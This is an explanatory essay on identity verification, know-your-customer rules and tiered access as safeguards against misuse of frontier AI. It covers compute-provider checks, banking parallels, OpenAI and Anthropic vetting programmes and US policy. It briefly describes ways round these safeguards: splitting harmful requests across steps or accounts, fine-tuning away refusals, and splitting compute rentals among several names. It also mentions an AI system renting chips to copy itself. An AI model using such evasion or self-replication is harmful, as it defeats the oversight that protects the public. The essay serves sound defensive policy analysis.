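# Identity checks and tiered access as safeguards against misuse of frontier AI

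## What identity checks and tiered access are, and the argument for them

Identity checks and tiered access are two ways for AI companies to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. An identity check confirms that a person or organisation is who they say they are, for example with an official photo ID and a live selfie. Tiered access gives users different capabilities, or stricter or looser safeguards, depending on how thoroughly the provider has vetted them. Both mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Both borrow from the know-your-customer (KYC) duties of banks, which must establish who a customer is and how risky they are, before and while serving them. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC for compute providers, which rent out the chips and infrastructure behind AI models. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic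 run access programmes for users of the models themselves.

Suppose someone gives a model a piece of software with a known flaw and asks whether the flaw can be exploited. The person could be a security engineer deciding what to patch first or an intruder looking for a way in. Both would word the request identically, and the same answer would serve either purpose, legitimate or harmful, which makes the capability dual-use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in a February 2026 report on cyber risks that malicious intent is very difficult to detect in this field and that effective screening often needs other clues, such as who is acting and against what target.

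Developers already run misuse classifiers, automated filters that flag or block requests and answers that look harmful. A classifier that sees only the text cannot tell a legitimate user from an attacker who asks the same question, so it either refuses both or answers both. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls these errors over-refusal and under-refusal, and gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user could be a vaccine researcher, or someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system and has split that plainly harmful question into mundane ones. Asking users to explain themselves in the chat doesn't help, because an attacker can make up a cover story. Wybitul concludes that the missing context has to come from outside the conversation, from hard-to-fake evidence such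 as ID checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates.

### Five steps

"Checking who the user is" covers five separate steps, and much confusion comes from crediting one of them with the work of another.

Identification establishes who a user claims to be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes guidelines on digital identity, defines a claimed identity in its *Glossary* as a declaration of unconfirmed personal attributes. A name typed into a sign-up form is only a claimed identity.

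Verification means checking whether a user's claim about their identity is true. NIST divides it into two steps. Validation confirms that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and verification in the narrow sense confirms that the applicant is the person the evidence describes. This is why a passport scan is usually paired with a live selfie. Logging in later is what NIST calls authentication, and it proves only that someone controls the password or key tied to the account. A thief with a verified customer's password therefore passes authentication without going through the identity check.

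In due diligence, the provider assesses how risky a user is by looking at what the person does, who they do it for, and what they want the model for.

Authorisation determines what a user may do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two ways to build it. The first gives reviewed users a separate, secured version of the model that has the dual-use capability, while everyone else gets a version without it. The second gives everybody the same model and checks permission only when a request involves the capability. Wybitul would set the strictness of the check by topic. In an illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.

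Monitoring asks what the user is actually doing, and continues for as long as the account is open.

### The same steps in a bank

Banks have carried out most of this sequence for decades. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the global standard against money laundering, and FATF (2012) tells countries to prohibit anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. In the United States the detailed rules come from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core requirements. A bank must

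- identify its customers and verify their identity;
- identify and verify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts, meaning the real people who own or control them;
- understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, so as to develop a risk profile;
- monitor the account, report suspicious transactions, and keep customer information up to date according to risk.

The table lists these duties beside the five steps. Its last column largely follows the explainer by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, on how AI companies could apply banking practices.

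| Step | Question | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Who do you claim to be? | Collect name, date of birth, address and an official number | Collect name and organisation |
| Verification | Is that true? | Inspect a passport or driving licence, or compare the details with other sources | Compare a photo ID with a selfie |
| Due diligence | How risky are you? | Learn the purpose of the account and build a risk profile | Ask for intended use and evidence of responsible handling |
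| Authorisation | What may you do? | Turn away people under sanctions | Grant or withhold particular capabilities |
| Monitoring | What are you doing? | Watch transactions and report suspicious ones | Watch prompts and outputs and report suspicious ones |

Authorisation has the weakest parallel in banking. None of FinCEN's four core requirements corresponds to it, and the nearest duty comes from sanctions law, which forbids making any funds available to listed people. A list of banned people isn't enough for tiered access, because the developer must also decide which capabilities each admitted customer gets.

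Companies are harder to check than individuals because a criminal can hide behind one. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define beneficial owners as anyone who holds at least 25% of a company's equity, directly or through other firms, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Each customer therefore has between one and five beneficial owners. In a worked example, Betty holds 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. Her total of 36⅔% makes her a beneficial owner, while Carl, who holds 16⅔%, is not checked. The bank must verify Betty's identity but need not investigate the ownership structure. It may rely on what the company's representative reports unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. An AI developer that copied this rule for business customers would have the same weakness, since it too would rely on what those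 customers reported about their ownership.

In February 2026 FinCEN allowed banks to check a company's owners when it first opens an account, rather than every time it opens another. After that, banks need to check again only when facts cast doubt on the earlier information or their own risk procedures call for it. They therefore rely more on monitoring for customers they already know.

### Two hard cases

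Identity verification alone can't distinguish a malicious person with a genuine passport from an honest researcher with no institution. Both give their real names and pass, so they have to be told apart at another step.

Due diligence helps against a malicious user if there is a record to find. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) adapt banks' know-your-customer checks to AI tools for biology. They would have providers turn away anyone who is on a government sanctions or export-control list or has been convicted under biological weapons law. These checks would miss someone who has not yet done anything, and Feldman and colleagues say that identity verification cannot detect gradual misuse without monitoring. They would compare what users do with what they said they would do. A researcher who declared work on influenza vaccines may well generate sequences that resemble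 viral proteins, and a reviewer would let the work go on. The same sequences from someone who declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would prompt a closer look. This comparison works against a careless liar, but a malicious user who declares vaccine research from the start, and has the background to make it plausible, gives the reviewer much less to notice.

Verification still has some value against this person. It ties misuse to a name, which may deter the person and helps investigators afterwards, and it makes it harder to return under a new account after a ban. Wybitul expects a commercial ID check, at under $2 per user, to serve mainly these purposes, and asks for domain-specific certificates where the risk is high.

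Honest researchers get stuck at due diligence because a reviewer cannot observe their intentions and judges them by their employer instead. Feldman and colleagues base their scheme on this kind of judgment. Scientists apply through their institution, which vouches for them and loses standing if they misuse the tool. Feldman and colleagues argue that a biological design is usually of no use without a laboratory, and that people with access to a laboratory usually have an affiliation. Someone without an affiliation could ask an institution to sponsor them, and a refusal would be treated as a further sign of risk. That inference seems hasty, because a university that gains nothing from sponsoring a stranger, and would answer for the stranger's conduct, has reason to decline whatever it thinks of the applicant.

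Employment is probably a worse stand-in in cybersecurity, where a person can do serious work with a laptop. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that smaller organisations may lack the resources to meet stringent vetting requirements and so lose access to beneficial AI. NIST's guidelines provide for a "trusted referee", a trained agent who can decide cases where an applicant can't meet the normal proofing requirements. That helps people who have trouble proving who they are, but the unaffiliated researcher has already done so and needs another way to show low risk, such as the interim manual approval that Wybitul suggests for researchers who face structural barriers.

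### The industry's account

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (30 June 2025) is the fullest statement of how leading developers see these measures. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US House of Representatives in June 2026, its executive director named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. References to developers' practice in *Frontier Mitigations* are primarily to the practice of these members.

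The Forum sorts protective measures into five families:

- **Capability limitation** tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data.
- **Behavioural alignment** trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
- **Detection and intervention** covers misuse classifiers and human review of what they flag.
- **Access control** governs who can use a model, which capabilities they can reach, and what the model itself can do to outside systems.
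- **Supporting ecosystem** measures help others to defend themselves, for example by sharing information about threats.

The Forum reports weaknesses in the measures that don't depend on knowing who the user is. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can restore knowledge that developers removed, or undo a model's training to refuse. Users can get past some classifiers by splitting a malicious request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Identity checks can help against the use of several accounts, because a provider that knows two accounts belong to one person can read their requests together.

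In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers put their ordinary safeguards on the version for general use and may add vetting when they offer a version with some of those safeguards relaxed. Vetting therefore mostly gives people access they would not otherwise have. The Forum's examples are safety researchers who need a model with less refusal training, and verified medical researchers who need to discuss the characteristics of pathogens for vaccine work. Such arrangements may be unnecessary if the standard safeguards suit all intended users.

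Wybitul argues that if a provider demands verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal, as before, or verify themselves and get an answer. Safety need not suffer either, provided the checks deter nearly all adversaries. Demanding verification for material that is now open to everyone would inconvenience legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries, but that is an average over all users, and a virologist would be affected far more often.

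The Frontier Model Forum proposes combining vetting with monitoring, particularly of users with elevated permissions, to detect access from unexpected places or suspicious patterns of automated requests. It also suggests that these users follow good security practice so that others can't gain access through their accounts. Developers can limit exposure further by releasing a model in stages, for example first to verified commercial customers, then to researchers with credentials, and finally to the public. The Forum acknowledges that these measures are in tension with privacy. It says that access controls without detailed monitoring might be more appropriate for users handling sensitive or classified information, but this would remove the step most likely to catch a malicious user whose identity documents are genuine.

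*Frontier Mitigations* reports no measurements of how well access control works. Its chapter on testing covers classifier accuracy and the detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), but gives no figures for how many malicious users vetting stops or how many honest ones it turns away. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on biological misuse that marked user verification as experimental or proposed, and listed friction, privacy, stolen identities and the exclusion of legitimate anonymous users among its limits. By February 2026, some developers were piloting trusted access for cyber defenders, according to the Forum.

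### The argument in four premises

The case for vetting users does not depend on any single company's programme. It needs all four of the following premises.

1. People reach dangerous AI capability mainly through providers, whether developers that host models or companies that rent out computing power. Those providers can refuse service.
2. Vetting separates malicious users from legitimate ones well enough to be useful, even though it makes mistakes in both directions.
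3. Those whom a provider refuses cannot soon get an equal substitute elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it without an account.
4. The harm that vetting averts outweighs what it costs legitimate users in privacy, delay and lost access.

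## Customer checks by companies that rent out computing power

Compute providers can turn away dangerous customers only if they know who their customers are, but in 2023 US law did not require US cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover renting out cloud computing. It repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

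In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed closing this gap by making compute providers check their largest customers. They also wanted the US government to know who was training the most capable models, whether in the US or abroad, because such models might help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons.

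### The proposal step by step

The checks would apply to customers whose rented chips perform more than a set total number of arithmetic operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold of roughly the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had reached that level. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer renting that much computing power could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly. It might have to lower the threshold as better algorithms achieved the same results with fewer operations, or it could raise it if society became better at coping with capable AI.

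Providers would track each customer's total computing use, warn them at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because an order that large takes thousands of scarce chips and usually a negotiation with the provider's sales staff. They also think most customers will use either far less than the threshold or far more.

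The checks are modelled on those used by banks. A customer would give the provider its incorporation documents, the names of its directors and the personal details of its beneficial owners. The provider would compare these with government registries. It would also ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, who would be subletting it. Egan and Heim add that providers should make sure every customer is a genuine legal entity, partly so that an AI system acting on its own could not rent chips to run copies of itself.

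Next, the provider would compare the customer with high-risk profiles that the government had defined, and report any match to the Commerce Department. Possible warning signs include

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations subject to export restrictions;
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern;
- large flows of data to or from such a country;
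- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

A report on a customer would not by itself lead to a refusal of service. Egan and Heim would forbid service above the threshold only to organisations on the Entity List that had no licence. Providers would keep records of the customers they served and those they turned away, for use in later investigations. Most of these warning signs would point to foreign governments and their suppliers, and a domestic group with ordinary funding and a plausible project would match none of them.

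The last step is to involve other countries, because if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy could move to providers in places with looser rules. Egan and Heim would begin with diplomacy, particularly with Japan and with European countries, which host about a quarter of the world's data centres. In time they would like an intergovernmental body for computing modelled on the Financial Action Task Force. The United States could ultimately enforce the standard by withholding chips, but Egan and Heim think goodwill would work better.

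### Why they prefer checks to a ban

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have barred people in China and Macau from using export-controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim object that US cloud companies would lose market share under a ban, while China built its own chips or rented elsewhere. They also argue that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones, because a provider can end a rental at any time and always knows how much each customer is using. A government cannot recall a chip after export, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

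This is a good argument for allowing small rentals. It is weaker for large ones, because ending a rental doesn't stop the customer from using a model they have already trained and downloaded. It is therefore important to check customers before they reach the threshold.

Egan and Heim say that the scheme doesn't require providers to look at customers' code or data. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they already have the data to estimate the total number of operations. The scheme would also work with "confidential computing", a service some providers sell that makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is processing.

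Because of this privacy, a provider can't easily confirm what a customer says it is doing. Training a new model and running an existing one can both use thousands of chips. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer's chips are connected and how many hours they run, which tend to differ between the two uses. Even when a customer is certainly training a model, the total number of operations is only a rough guide to the size of the final training run, because development involves repeated attempts and can use two to four times as many operations as that run.

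### Splitting a project to stay under the threshold

An illustration with round numbers shows how the threshold would work. Suppose it is 10²⁵ operations, and a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice the chips achieve 40% of that speed, and the customer runs them for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

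The customer would trigger the 50% warning on day 15 and the 80% warning on day 24, and cross the threshold on day 29. A provider that sees only chip-hours would not know that the chips ran at 40% of full speed, so it would have to assume a speed. If it assumed full speed, it would record the crossing on day 12.

Now suppose the customer divides the same work evenly among several names, and no provider connects them.

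| Customer names | Operations per name | Share of threshold | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 104% | Both warnings, then the threshold |
| 2 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 52% | The 50% warning |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | Nothing |
| 10 | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 10% | Nothing |

A customer can avoid the threshold by splitting its computing between two names, and can avoid the warnings as well by using three. Banks call this structuring. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers began to spread their money over several accounts or several days, and Congress eventually made structuring a crime.

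Egan and Heim have two replies. Each provider would be responsible for noticing when one organisation poses as several customers, which they think providers probably do already to stop people getting round their terms of service. Providers could also share information to catch a customer who buys a little from each, though US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim take some hope from a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they ask for similar guidance on computing. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

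The way large models are trained also makes it harder to avoid checks by splitting up a rental. Developers prefer a single cluster with fast connections between the chips, which they could not get by renting from ten companies. They might get one by renting under ten names from the same company, but they would have to ask for the chips to be connected, which would reveal that the renters were working together. This protection would weaken if developers learned to train well across distant sites.

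Shell companies are harder to deal with. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners, due to take effect in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind one. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider cannot count on the rule. Egan and Heim also suggested spot checks by government investigators, which are practical because so few customers would be above the threshold.

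### What the banks' experience suggests about enforcement and cost

Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston for ignoring the requirements led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim conclude that a regulator of compute providers should be willing to impose substantial penalties from the start, and they suggest paying employees who report violations. They propose that a new unit of the Commerce Department supervise providers, though they expect providers to know far more about the technology than its officials.

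The cost to banks has been high. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and covers much more than identity checks. A scheme for computing would cost far less, since it would affect only a few large providers and a small number of their customers. That advantage would shrink if the threshold stayed fixed. Egan and Heim note that the computing power used in training was doubling every six to twelve months, which would bring more developers above the threshold each year.

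### Misuse that stays below the threshold

The scheme's main limit as a safeguard against misuse is that it covers only the training of large models. Egan and Heim exclude the running of finished models, though they note that overseeing it might become useful later. They acknowledge that some specialised models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing much computing power, and they leave those models to other safeguards.

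Someone who misuses an existing model does not need to cross the threshold. If they use it through the developer's website, the compute provider's customer is the developer, and the provider never deals with the user. If they download an open-weight model and rent chips to run it, they will be one of the provider's small customers. Eight of the chips in the illustration, running for 30 days, would perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because it would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

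*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave compute providers a wider role that includes the running of models. It describes four functions for providers: securing models and data against theft, keeping records that let investigators trace an incident to a real person or company, verifying what customers report about themselves and their systems, and enforcing rules by restricting access. For example, a provider might refuse to host an unlicensed model, or shut down a system that was spreading from computer to computer. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny boarding when the rules require it.

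Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from the large-scale running of a model, and measure the computing power each uses, with information they mostly already have. To learn finer details, such as what data went into a model, providers would need access to the customer's code and data. So a provider might learn that a customer is running a large model but not that the customer is using it to plan an attack. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of compute providers, so the model's developer still has to deal with people who type harmful requests into a chatbot.

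### US law since 2021

The US government had called for cloud companies to check customers' identities before Egan and Heim wrote. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify and record the identity of people who open accounts, to counter malicious hacking. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further. As Heim and colleagues describe it, cloud companies were to run identification programmes for foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the same rules to apply to domestic customers working at the frontier of AI.

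The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the department still had a legal basis for identity checks but lost the more recent mandate for reports on training.

Since then the government has worked mainly through export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The new administration still applied many of the same customer checks as conditions of individual agreements and licences, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

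BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case licences for sending Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The exporter must certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and must list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS says it will routinely check that these certifications are accurate. But the operator of a data centre in China does the daily screening, and it has less reason than a US company to turn away the customers the US government worries about.

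Congress has considered giving BIS broader powers. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

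In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a separate Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The banks' record is discouraging, since most of them neglected even legally required reports for more than a decade.

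BIS then issued an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through "data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

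The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the earlier illustration work with 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000, and 750 of them reach the limit. They would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule depends on the size of the rental rather than the work done so far, so it can apply to a customer long before Egan and Heim's scheme would.

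The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unified whole, so an operator can't escape it by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among linked sites. According to Morrison Foerster, sites without such links count separately, so a customer could apparently avoid the rule by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated companies.

To comply, a data centre operator has to find out where its customers' parent companies are headquartered. This customer check is much narrower than the one Egan and Heim proposed. The new rule would not cover an American or European company that rented the same chips to train a dangerous model.

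## Tiered access to models, and what users must disclose to get it

Companies that rent out chips see little of what people do with finished models, so the models' developers have to check those people themselves. A developer usually offers everyone a restricted version of a model and gives vetted users a less restricted one. It can loosen its misuse classifiers for these users or train a second version of the model to refuse less often.

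OpenAI compared these two methods in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), using requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with the usual classifiers and only 2.0% with looser safeguards for vetted users, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on the same model and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test was designed around the riskiest requests, so it probably understates how much looser classifiers help with everyday security work.

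Vetted users mainly get permission to do more with a model, and only sometimes get a more capable one. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws and judging how serious they were. It also did better on one of two tests of turning known flaws into working attacks. It did worse on a test that also graded written reports, which OpenAI thinks is because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is for everyone and has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, while Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users.

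### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme early in 2026. By May it had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ. In one example, a user requested working attack code for a published flaw in web software. A defender might use such code to test a repair. GPT-5.5 refused by default and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions, but it wrote the code for a vetted user.

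A second request was to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 refused even for the vetted user, but offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for users who had passed stronger verification, built the attack and reported success against a test server.

Neither request included evidence that the user had permission to attack anything, so OpenAI relied on what it already knew about the user. It says its safeguards still block vetted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems, but a model can't easily determine who owns a system from its internet address.

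In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds access to the specially trained models. OpenAI first offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red, according to OpenAI's help page, though a few had access as exceptions. Users also now needed Red, rather than Blue, to get looser safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Apart from those exceptions, researchers without an organisation could therefore get looser safeguards only on older models.

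### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic expanded its own programme from one level of access to three on 6 October 2026. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In the second column, "penetration testing" means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
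|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | The same, plus proof of a security programme or a record of testing | Proof of identity, authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
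| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some uses are prohibited in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule doesn't cover users who hide their intent.

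The evidence for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's internal team must

- prove that the company has a security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders for finding flaws for at least 12 months;
- name the team's leader and its approximate size;
- confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance;
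- supply professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

A specialist testing firm needs only one form of proof, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A firm with neither can show that it registered at least a year ago, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for clients.

Anthropic also asks Red Team applicants to attest to security measures, including background checks and control over the devices their staff use. A firm could lie about these, but Anthropic can enforce some of the other measures itself, for instance by withholding access until a customer has turned off API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach the model.

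A researcher who works alone and earns bounties by reporting flaws to software companies can apply for Defense Access with a passport, a selfie and a description of her work. She should hear back in about two days. This access lets her confirm that a flaw is real. If she wants to develop attack code to show a sceptical company how serious the flaw is, she may need Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for.

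She could register a company, but it would need a CVE credit in its own name or an accreditation. Without either, she would have to wait a year and find a second certified tester. If she also tests systems for paying clients, she needs separate approval for that work, because Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an applicant's own systems and independent bounty work.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because running a power grid is different from attacking one to test it.

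### Releasing a model in stages

Access can also widen over time. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 organisations had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), which contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to verify many more defenders. Anthropic later added about 150 more in more than fifteen countries.

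In August Anthropic began offering results from Mythos 5 without direct access to the model (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A business customer can have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't ask it to write an attack. This removes much of the opportunity for misuse, though a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used open-source code would still help an attacker.

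Since October the Cyber Verification Program has covered Mythos models in all three tiers, so an individual with Defense Access can use one. A lone researcher can now get looser safeguards on Anthropic's latest Mythos model but not on OpenAI's latest general models, which partly reverses the contrast Axios drew in April.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme in biology. It announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research, in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Companies with a business agreement can apply, and laboratories at US universities have a separate route, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains. Under both routes, access goes through an institution, as in the scheme Feldman and colleagues proposed.

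### The government's part in choosing customers

For part of 2026 the US government also helped decide who could use new models. An executive order of 2 June told three agencies, including the National Security Agency, to use classified tests of hacking ability to set a threshold for "covered frontier models", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

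On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Anthropic took both models offline to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them. A developer that doesn't know its users' nationalities can hardly comply any other way, so better identity checks might have let American users keep their access.

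Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC reported in July that the government had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House described participation as voluntary.

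The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics argue that the government created one anyway, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress, accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, so nobody outside the administration can check how officials choose. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

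Secret criteria also make mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic says publicly what evidence it wants from applicants, and lets those it rejects try again after seven days. By contrast, a company that the government left off a list in June couldn't know what to change.

The June restrictions no longer apply. The government lifted the export controls on Mythos 5, and on 8 July it cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. The order and its framework remain in place. The government's only stated role in the companies' current rules for applicants is to help review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

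### What the checks cost legitimate users

The fourth premise of the case for vetting is that the harm it prevents outweighs these drawbacks. The access programmes mostly follow Wybitul's principle of asking for verification only where the provider would otherwise refuse, since users who don't apply can still use the ordinary model. Some of Anthropic's other rules require verification beyond those cases.

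Anthropic may ask users for identification when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety or legal reasons, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. The user shows a physical government ID to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor called Persona collects and holds the images, and may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and deletion. It can view the images through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them.

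The first drawback is that someone could steal these documents. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to review age appeals. Stolen ID photos are harder to deal with than stolen passwords, because replacing a passport takes time and money and people can't replace their faces.

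Outsourcing keeps the document images out of Anthropic's own systems, where a thief could otherwise steal them. But Discord had outsourced the work too. Although a specialist such as Persona may protect documents better than a general customer-service contractor, it is also a more attractive target because it collects them for many clients.

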